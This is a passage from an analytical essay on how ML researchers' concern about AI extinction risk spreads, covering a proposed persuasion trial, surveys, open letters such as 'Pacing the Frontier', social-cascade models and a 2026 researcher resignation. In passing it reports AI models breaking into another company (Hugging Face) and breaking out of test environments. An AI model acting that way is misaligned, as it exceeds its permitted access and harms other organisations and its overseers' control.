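Podcasts fall somewhere in between, since even a host who presses the guest hard cannot raise every listener's objections. They could provide much of the same benefit as conversation if that benefit comes mainly from its length, but they will provide much less if it comes from addressing each person's own doubts. In that case, talking with a colleague who has heard the podcast may influence a researcher more than listening to it.

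### A trial that could tell them apart

Researchers who study conspiracy theories have already designed experiments suited to this question. In *Just the Facts* (2026), some participants discuss a belief with an AI model, others receive a single message tailored to them, and a control group also talks with the model. In some versions, the researchers tell participants beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds, or present the exchange as a debate.

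A similar trial with ML researchers could start by inviting conference authors to a study about the future of AI, without mentioning risk, and paying them all the same. Two weeks before anything else, participants would estimate the chance of extinction or disempowerment and write down their main reasons. A computer would then put each of them into one of five groups:

- a 45-minute conversation in which an ML researcher makes the case for loss of control and answers objections
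- a short written reply to the reasons that the participant gave
- a 45-minute podcast with the same arguments as the conversation
- a five-minute passage with the core of the argument
- a 45-minute conversation about some other question in ML

Comparing the two conversations would separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a pleasant talk with a colleague. If the conversation about risk also did better than the podcast, the reason would probably be that people could answer back. Comparing the podcast with the passage would give a rough idea of the effect of length, although speech and text differ in other ways. The written reply would show whether answering a person's own objections is enough without discussion.

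The questions afterwards should cover both the participant's objection and their overall estimate of the risk. *Just the Facts* points out that people may concede that their reasons for a belief were wrong and still hold the belief. An ML researcher could likewise admit that an off switch is no guarantee and still put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. Different people should ask the questions again after six months, so that participants aren't answering the person who tried to persuade them. The team could also check whether participants had attended a safety workshop or published on the subject, since few people would do either just to please the researchers. The analysis would keep everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, including those who stopped the podcast after ten minutes.

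Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 45 per cent of the control group put the danger at 10 per cent or more, the team would need about 170 people in each group, or 850 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent in another group. It would also need some extra people to allow for dropouts. If only 5 per cent of those invited accepted, as in Gates's study, the team would have to write to about 17,000 researchers, fewer than AI Impacts contacted in 2023. The two conversation groups would require 340 conversations, three and a half times as many as Gates held. Several interviewers would have to share the work, which would make the result depend less on any one interviewer's personality.

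A group that talks to a sceptic for 45 minutes would also be a useful addition. If those researchers moved as far towards LeCun's view as others moved towards Hinton's, the trial would show that talking to someone can change researchers' views, but it would provide little evidence about who has the better argument.

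## What researchers think their colleagues believe, and the effect of open letters

A researcher who comes to take AI risk seriously has to decide whether to say so at work. That decision depends partly on what they think their colleagues believe, and they can be badly wrong. When most members of a group misjudge what most of them think, it is called pluralistic ignorance. This tends to happen when people keep a view to themselves and take everyone else's silence as disagreement.

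Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers are worried about catastrophic AI risk, but only 10 of them say so. An observer who counts only those who speak up would think that 10 researchers are worried. Each of the 30 who keep quiet may make the same count, conclude that about 90 colleagues would disagree, and stay quiet.

Observers can just as easily overestimate the worry. If only five of the 60 unworried researchers say so, then 15 people have spoken and 10 of them sounded alarmed. An observer who treats the speakers as a fair sample will think that two-thirds of the field is worried. Newspaper readers are more likely to make this mistake because they hear only from those who speak. People inside the field can see how many colleagues never mention the subject, so they are probably more prone to underestimate the worry.

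### Surveys, lists and common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose a confidential survey finds the 40 worried researchers and the organisers email the result to each participant. A doctoral student now knows that 40 people share her concern, but she doesn't know whether her supervisor opened the email. If he still believes the number is 10, he may think her eccentric, and she has to allow for that when she chooses a thesis topic.

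Publishing the result helps because people can discuss the figure. But the student still can't tell whether any of the 40 are in her department, and none of them has committed to anything in front of colleagues.

Unlike the survey, a public list of names lets each signatory see who else signed and know that the others can see her name too. Anyone who mocks the concern in a meeting has to consider that someone in the room may have signed and that everyone there may know it. Young academics may find the name of a colleague in their own department more useful than that of a Turing Award winner.

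An open letter's list of signatories does not show how many people read the letter and refused to sign, or how many never saw it, so the list cannot replace a survey as a measure of opinion.

### What language researchers guessed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 disputed statements and guessed what share of active researchers in the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges such as 20 to 40 per cent. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified.

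Two statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined. Of those who took a side, 58 per cent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57 per cent agreed that recent work was a significant step towards AGI. Researchers guessed that their colleagues would divide in much the same way. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers had a good sense of how controversial AGI was.

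On other subjects, the guesses were often far out.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
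| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

Every average guess in the table lies between 47 and 65 per cent, although actual agreement ranged from 17 to 88 per cent. People who don't know what their colleagues think may well guess near the middle, which will be nearly right whenever opinion is evenly divided. The accurate guesses about AGI are therefore weak evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views on it. Confidence did not indicate accuracy. Respondents who called themselves completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

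About 36 per cent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, which was the statement closest to catastrophic risk. Michael and colleagues point out gaps of 11 or 12 points between respondents' guesses and the actual results on other statements but don't mention one here, so the guesses were presumably not far off. If so, the survey does not show pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe among NLP researchers in 2022. Several respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed with milder wording, so more than 36 per cent may have been seriously concerned.

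Respondents also underestimated their colleagues' optimism. About 87 per cent expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future, at least 15 percentage points more than the average guess. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate, which could skew people's impression of the field. Their sample has a similar problem, as 37 per cent of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter.

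These findings all predate ChatGPT. Researchers' opinions and their guesses about their colleagues' opinions may both have changed a great deal since then. Asking participants in a current survey to guess the overall result would be an easy way to find out.

### A fringe topic at a major conference

In *Facing ai extinction*, the ML researcher David Krueger (2023) recalled that the White House press secretary couldn't suppress a laugh when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone. Krueger was already wondering in April 2023 why more of his expert colleagues weren't speaking up.

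Sara Hooker, then head of the research non-profit Cohere for AI, thought the experts were simply interested in other things. At the end of May 2023, she told VentureBeat that public discussion treated existential risk as the dominant view of AI, but that it had been a "fringe topic" earlier that month at ICLR, one of the main ML conferences. The few researchers there who talked about it said they felt marginalised.

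Five months later, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at ICLR and five other venues. At least four in ten put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. So a large minority of the people who publish at such conferences thought the danger was far from negligible in the same year that Hooker heard hardly anyone discuss it.

Hooker was describing conversation and AI Impacts measured private estimates, so both can be right. The gap looks like the example of the 40 and the 10, but fear of colleagues is only one possible reason for it. Researchers may also have been silent because they rarely thought about the subject. Only about a tenth of the survey's participants had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests lack of interest explains much of the silence. The existence of a marginalised few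 at ICLR suggests social pressure also explains some of it. An open letter can do much more for researchers who are afraid to speak than for those who lack interest in the subject.

Critics of the extinction debate also guessed at what other researchers believed. Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that most AI researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were "wildly over-reacting" to how fluent language models sounded. He has known the field for decades and may have been right, but he was relying on the kind of impression that was often wrong in the NLP survey.

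### From a research programme to a ban

The first letters demanded little, and researchers could sign them without changing their own work. The 2015 letter from the Puerto Rico meeting called only for research. Two years later, a conference at Asilomar in California produced a list of principles. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes several, including that AI developers should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" and that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI.

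In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a much more specific letter, which urged AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it. Bengio signed, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either, and their companies went on training new models.

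The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the next letter on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi, more than 350 people had signed it. This time the heads of all three companies signed, along with Hinton and Bengio.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists textbook authors and professors from Chinese universities among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact.

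Employees became more visible in 2024, when a group of current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to be more open about the risks. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the most drastic demand so far, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

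SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories, including Hinton, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and half a dozen former members of Congress. It found only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among them, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement concerned superintelligence, which usually means something far more capable than AGI, although SiliconANGLE describes the target as AGI. A researcher who wanted to build human-level AI and stop there could have signed it.

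### What the 2023 statement was for

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, says in its preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion", and to make it common knowledge that more and more experts and other prominent people took those risks seriously.

The statement probably made it easier for researchers to voice the same concern in some workplaces than in others. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, so their employees were unlikely to get into trouble for agreeing with it. Researchers at Meta, where no leader signed, or in university departments with no signatory had less protection.

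It may also have made other opinions harder to voice. Yacine Jernite, an ML researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that the flood of attention to existential risk put social pressure on colleagues who worked on present problems. He was tempted to draft a counter-letter but decided that he had better things to do. Without a list from the critics, someone comparing names in June 2023 would have found hundreds on one side and scattered interviews on the other. Hooker also relied on argument rather than a letter. Brownell (2023) reported in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* that she said at a conference that month that she hoped technical researchers could discuss the matter more seriously.

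Publishing the list of names was almost enough to achieve the second aim. Once major newspapers had printed it, researchers could no longer credibly claim that only cranks worried about extinction, or expect colleagues to believe it. Some supporters claimed much more. In ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Connor Leahy, head of the London company Conjecture, commented on the statement by saying it was "common knowledge" and "commonly accepted" that the threats from AI were real. But the list could only make it common knowledge that many experts believed in the threat. Whether they were right was still in dispute, and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained that journalists often reported existential threats as fact.

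Others doubted that extinction risk needed more attention. On the day of the launch, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the subject had already gone mainstream that year and that 10 Downing Street had invoked it. In their view, history suggests that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

The reception of the idea seems to have changed after the statement. When a reporter raised extinction at the White House again, nobody laughed, according to the newsletter *AI 14 a very good sentence*. But Hinton had spent the same month giving interviews, so the statement may not have caused the change, and the reaction of reporters and officials may not reflect what ML researchers thought.

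Researchers' private estimates of the danger barely moved, since the median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys was the same in October 2023 as in 2022. The open letters may still have succeeded, because their organisers wanted to get people to speak, which people can do without changing their minds.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It argues that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" automated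 AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a user called akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures on launch day. It had 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon, whose resignation post spread widely that September, was among the signatories. By 2 August, Willison found 1,324 signatures.

The 20 names at the top of the site included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Amodei was the only head of a leading AI company among them. Altman and Hassabis were not on that list, although OpenAI endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi noted that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

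The petition had spread inside the companies first. Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*, relaying Bloomberg, says employees of OpenAI and Anthropic passed it around and shared it with staff at Google DeepMind when it was still unclear how many would sign. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, counted signatories at nearly a dozen firms on launch day. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The organisers had some say in how names appeared. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he signed with his real name, but they decided that the pseudonym was "cooler".

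Neither Bloomberg's launch report nor Business Report's summary gives the date of the petition's first draft. The date matters because OpenAI had disclosed its models' breach of Hugging Face the week before the launch. If drafting began before that disclosure, the breach could explain why so many people signed the petition but not why it was written.

The central idea was certainly older. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace such an acceleration deliberately, and the statement uses almost the same words. A week would also have been a short time for employees of rival companies to agree on a text and collect more than 1,000 names, though fear might have made them move that fast.

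About 24 per cent of the launch signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous. That is a lot for a statement that asked no company to slow down and had the endorsement of two of the largest employers. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have disliked publicity or wanted to avoid abuse on social media. Anonymous signatures add to the count but don't help a nervous colleague find out who agrees with them.

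### Short texts and specific demands

People who draft an open letter have to choose between asking for more and attracting more signatories. Suppose that among 100 company researchers, 80 would support preparing for a slowdown, 30 would support a slowdown now and 10 would support a ban. A letter that demands a ban can get at most 10 signatures, and one that recommends preparation can get 80. But someone who reads the second letter can't tell which of the signatories, if any, would also support a slowdown now or a ban.

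The letters since 2023 roughly fit this pattern.

| | Demand | Signatories at launch | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Six-month pause on the largest training runs | Over 1,000 | None |
| May 2023 | None beyond "a global priority" | Over 350 | All three |
| October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Hundreds | None |
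| July 2026 | Tools for pacing AI development later | 1,134 | Amodei |

Signature totals are a poor measure of support because organisers invited different people each time. The choices of the three company heads are more informative. None of them would sign a demand to stop training, but two months later all three signed a sentence that required nothing of them. However, gentler wording can't fully explain why the number of current OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed rose from two in October 2025 to more than 800 in July 2026. By then the models had become much more capable, two of them had just broken into another company, and the organisers of the 2026 petition had set out to recruit employees.

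thezvi thinks that the 2026 wording got as much as possible from both sides of this trade-off. He credits its drafters with separating preparation from action, replacing "pause" with "pacing", and leaving the full scale of the existential threat unstated. People could therefore sign without accepting any particular view of the danger.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the statement "softpedals". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it. Its engineers would look foolish if they opened a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Of the statement's three reasons for buying time, he considered "address emerging risks" the strongest, but he objected that it was ambiguous. He suspects that outsiders may take it to mean models that sometimes break out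 of a test environment, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity.

thezvi agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible and thinks it had to be. He may be right if the aim is to win the government's support for a first step. For creating common knowledge of how frightened company researchers are, Soares has the better argument, because a reader cannot learn from a signature something that the drafters took care to leave out.

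Careful wording did not prevent misreading. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried a CNN report, said the staff had urged the US government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause".

### Networks and employers

People usually sign a petition because somebody they know sends it to them, so the number of signatures depends heavily on who knows whom. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided each company's signatures by its LinkedIn headcount and found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough, partly because some signatories worked elsewhere in Google.

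The petition doesn't show that Anthropic's employees are five times as worried as Google's. It circulated early at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed it, which must have encouraged employees there to sign. The launch list also includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so it isn't a count of ML researchers.

About 4 per cent of employees across the three companies had signed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was still glad that this was "consensus across labs", and Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was strong consensus. They may have meant only that senior people at every major rival had signed. If they meant it literally, they were wrongly treating the signatories as a fair sample of the field. It would be equally wrong to count the other 96 per cent as opponents, since many had probably never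 seen the petition.

Defenders of these lists of signatories can fairly argue that networks help create common knowledge. A Google engineer who recognises the names of six people from her own building learns whom she can talk to, even if the list is useless as a poll.

Employers' interests are a more serious difficulty. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main criticisms. Critics suspect large companies of wanting rules that keep smaller competitors out. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky accused the signatories of bad faith because some of them run the companies concerned and "could just stop". The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves.

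The usual answer to Sinofsky is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals without making the world safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better individually by not cooperating. This answer is sound for a long slowdown, and it explains why the petition asks for international tools, which at least partly answers Catalini. It is less convincing for a short slowdown. According to thezvi, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had already halted some work to deal with its alignment problems, so a company can evidently stop alone for a while.

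The accusation that the motive is to keep competitors out is hard to test, and The Next Web points out that nobody has proved it. The evidence from Meta counts against it as an explanation for individual signatures. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta employees who signed were departing from their boss's stated view, while Anthropic employees were agreeing with theirs. Each of the 62 signatures from Meta is therefore better evidence of personal conviction than each of the 533 from Anthropic.

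### One sentence, several meanings

Signatories could add a personal comment, and the comments show how differently they understood the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the world to coordinate to slow a "deadly race". His colleague Micah Carroll thinks an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, may soon be urgent. Joshua Achiam, also then listed at OpenAI, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive, The Decoder reports. Danny Sawyer of Google believes deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would still be better than panic in a crisis.

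These signatories disagree widely, but all of them, including Sawyer, accept that somebody should work out in advance how to slow AI development, which is the only request in the sentence they signed. The 1,134 signatures are therefore good evidence of support for preparation, but not a useful measure of support for a slowdown. The comments are more informative, but only 70 people, about 6 per cent of the signatories, had left one by launch day.

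John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. At least two people changed their estimate of what others believed. thezvi took the letter as strong evidence that support for avoiding disaster was greater than he had thought, and Daniel Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities for how the world will handle AI, mainly in response to it. But both had been writing about the danger for years, and neither works at a frontier company. A better test would have been to ask Google engineers who had never discussed the subject at work how many of their colleagues were worried, first in early July and again in August.

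## Conditions under which acceptable opinion shifts quickly

What researchers are willing to say about AI risk can change within days, far faster than their private estimates have moved between surveys. In most social science models of such sudden shifts, people watch what others do before deciding whether to speak, so a tiny difference at the start can determine whether one person speaks or nearly everyone does.

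### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the simplest model of how acceptable opinion shifts quickly in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of other people who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd that might riot, but the model works equally well for researchers deciding whether to say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

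Suppose each of 100 researchers will speak only after hearing a certain number of colleagues speak, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first. The researcher with a threshold of 1 has then heard one colleague and speaks too, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have spoken. If the threshold of 1 were changed to 2, the first researcher would still speak, but the other 99 would stay silent because each would need to hear at least two colleagues.

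An outsider would probably describe the first group as an alarmed field and the second as a sensible field with one eccentric, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Granovetter found a similar jump when he used a bell-shaped spread of thresholds with an average of 25. As he widened the spread, the number who acted rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

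Average opinion is a poor guide to whether a cascade is near. A survey would have to ask how many colleagues would have to voice an opinion before each researcher did too, and nobody seems to have asked ML researchers that. In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can also see what everyone else does, whereas a researcher may know the views of only a few people in the same building.

### Hidden opinions

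The economist Timur Kuran explained where such thresholds might come from. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the term "preference falsification" for stating a view other than one's own because of the expected social penalty for honesty. People weigh that penalty against the discomfort of pretending. The penalty shrinks as more people openly share their view, and at some point honesty becomes the easier choice. A researcher's threshold can fall because the private belief grows stronger, or because the head of the company has started saying something similar.

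Kuran used the theory to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. *Now Out of Never* (1991) cites a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. On this theory, a sudden shift is hard to foresee because people who hide their opinions also hide how close the group is to changing.

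A rapid shift in opinion is much easier to explain afterwards, because people who had kept quiet now say they always agreed. Some will be telling the truth, but others will be adjusting to the new majority, which is preference falsification in the opposite direction.

### Committed minorities

Damon Centola and colleagues tested tipping points in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both the same face, and each player suggested a name for it. Players earned money if the two names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but each group soon settled on one name.

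The team then added confederates who kept giving a different name, whatever their partners did. They made up about 15 to 35 per cent of each group. Below roughly 25 per cent, they converted hardly anyone. At that share or above, most of the other players switched to the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to cause the switch.

The tipping point is not always a quarter, because the predicted share depends on details such as how many past rounds players remember. The players also had no reason to care which name won, whereas a researcher who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has a reason to hold out. About 4 per cent of staff at the three biggest companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July, well short of a quarter, and signing a petition once is a much weaker commitment than giving the same answer in every conversation.

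### Copying and repetition

People may also join in because they think others know something they don't. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose each researcher examines the evidence alone and has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right conclusion. They then announce their conclusions in turn, hearing earlier announcements but not the reasons for them. If the first two agree, a third who privately disagrees is outnumbered and sensibly goes along. Because the third would have said the same thing either way, the fourth learns nothing from that announcement and also goes along, as does everyone after.

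With those numbers, and a coin toss to settle ties, the group reaches the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, which is barely better than one researcher working alone. If 100 researchers had instead written down their conclusions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, adds that people judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. Each news report makes the danger easier to recall, which increases demand for more reports, and people with doubts may keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. Activists can deliberately start or speed up this process. One of the paper's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood near Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump, where Kuran and Sunstein thought public alarm had far exceeded the evidence of harm.

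These models apply whether the central claim is true or false. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so its size is not evidence either way. But it can reveal how people felt beforehand. If researchers have been falsifying their preferences, the first to speak out give information about what the field believes, though they could all be mistaken. Later speakers give less, because disagreeing may be riskier by then. How strongly the speakers' agreement supports the claim depends on how many of them examined the evidence for themselves before hearing the others, and usually only a small share did.

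### The first days after Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Jacob Coxon's accusation was narrower than many summaries suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, but not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what companies would do later because of the race.

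Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reproduces Coxon's remark that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which is a fair description of preference falsification.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon confirmed that the fear was real, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He also admitted that the company, despite its efforts, had so far found no way to align superintelligence. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a Wall Street Journal article, says he replied within minutes, while Stanciuc says he replied the following day. The timestamps that Zeteo reproduces put his post 83 minutes after Coxon's.

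Other insiders followed. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", a phrase that some retellings also credit to his colleague Samuel Marks. Marks separately said that AI developers think their technology might cause extinction or something similarly grave, perhaps within a few years, according to a translation in Huxiu's Chinese report *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026). Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not give a probability for literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to get through safely.

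Wolfe was quoting Hubinger's post, not Coxon's, which is a small but direct sign of one insider's statement prompting the next, as a threshold model would predict. A more senior figure, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's non-profit board, also spoke up that week. He saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*).

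Politicians reacted just as fast. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had promised a bill to pause AI development, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. But Sanders had not changed his mind. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that he and the congressman Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. On 11 September, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing the AI race.

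Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September that called for slower progress, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Altman and Hassabis backed the essay. Elon Musk also backed it, though he had dismissed Coxon's warning as a psychological operation days earlier, according to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a translated personal essay.

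In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the software blogger paddo concludes that Amodei and Coxon agreed only on the diagnosis. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Paddo's conclusion seems right, and it shows the limit of what had become acceptable. By mid-September the head of a leading company could publicly agree that AI might kill everyone, but none of the leading companies' heads had endorsed a ban.

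### What 169 million views measure

News organisations reported different totals for Coxon's audience and often did not say what they had counted. The Associated Press wrote that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives a total of more than 170 million for the whole thread in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. But the copy of the first post that Osterhout embedded shows 169 million views for that post alone. View counts can also exceed the number of people reached, because someone who sees a post several times can add several views.

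Coxon is usually compared with Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's, whose count covers the first 48 hours. On these figures, Coxon's first post had 28 times as many views as Leike's. The gap may be smaller, because the sentence Lichtenberg uses to identify Leike's post came partway through a thread. Coxon's third post, also partway through a thread, had 24.1 million views by 10 September, about four times Leike's figure.

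ML researchers can have made up very little of this audience. AI Impacts found working addresses for about 20,000 authors at the main venues in 2023. If each had viewed Coxon's first post ten times, they would account for about 0.1 per cent of its views. The view count measures public attention, and the statements by Hubinger and his colleagues, though few, are far better evidence of a change among researchers.

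### Leike, Sharma and Coxon compared

Warnings from people leaving AI jobs were not new. Huxiu's report repeats a Silicon Valley joke that people who leave an ordinary technology job say they are starting a new adventure, while those who leave an AI job say they have looked into the abyss and will retire to write poetry. Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma, from Anthropic's safeguards team, warned that "the world is in peril".

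| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private concern among researchers | Widespread | Widespread | Widespread |
| Current colleagues who publicly agreed | Few, if any | Few, if any | At least five within two days |
| Cost of speaking | High | Probably lower | Probably lower |
| Majority of public against data centres | No | Just forming | Yes |
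| Recent break-in by AI models | No | No | Yes |

Hidden agreement alone cannot explain the difference. AI Impacts' survey had found widespread private concern seven months before Leike resigned. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* makes the same point, that researchers' fears have "never exactly been a secret". It is also unclear how much Hubinger, Marks and Benton had been hiding, since all three are AI safety researchers and their colleagues must have known they were worried.

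Hidden agreement may still have been necessary, because without it nobody would have confirmed Coxon's account. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the ML researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) says he thinks a substantial group at the frontier companies holds similar views, though he is not sure it is a majority. His testimony is useful because he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

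### Who confirmed the warning

Coxon's resignation reached further than Leike's or Hinton's, even though Leike had much stronger credentials and Hinton had the strongest of the three. Coxon was unknown to the public and had been at Anthropic for four months. His one advantage as a witness was that he built models instead of studying their dangers, so readers could not dismiss him as someone whose job was to worry about AI.

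paddo gives more weight to the people who stayed. After earlier resignations, nobody senior inside the companies said much, but this time the head of alignment science agreed within an hour and a half and attached a number. Colleagues with jobs to lose had turned one man's complaint into something close to an official admission. Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views of its own by 10 September, so the confirmation certainly reached a large share of the audience.

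It is still uncertain whether the replies caused Coxon's posts to spread. People reply to a post partly because many others are already reading it, and Wang did not write until the following day, when Coxon's posts had already spread around the world. Hubinger replied much earlier. An hourly record of views would help settle this. If Coxon's post was already spreading unusually fast in the 83 minutes before Hubinger replied, something other than that reply started the spread.

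### The cost of speaking

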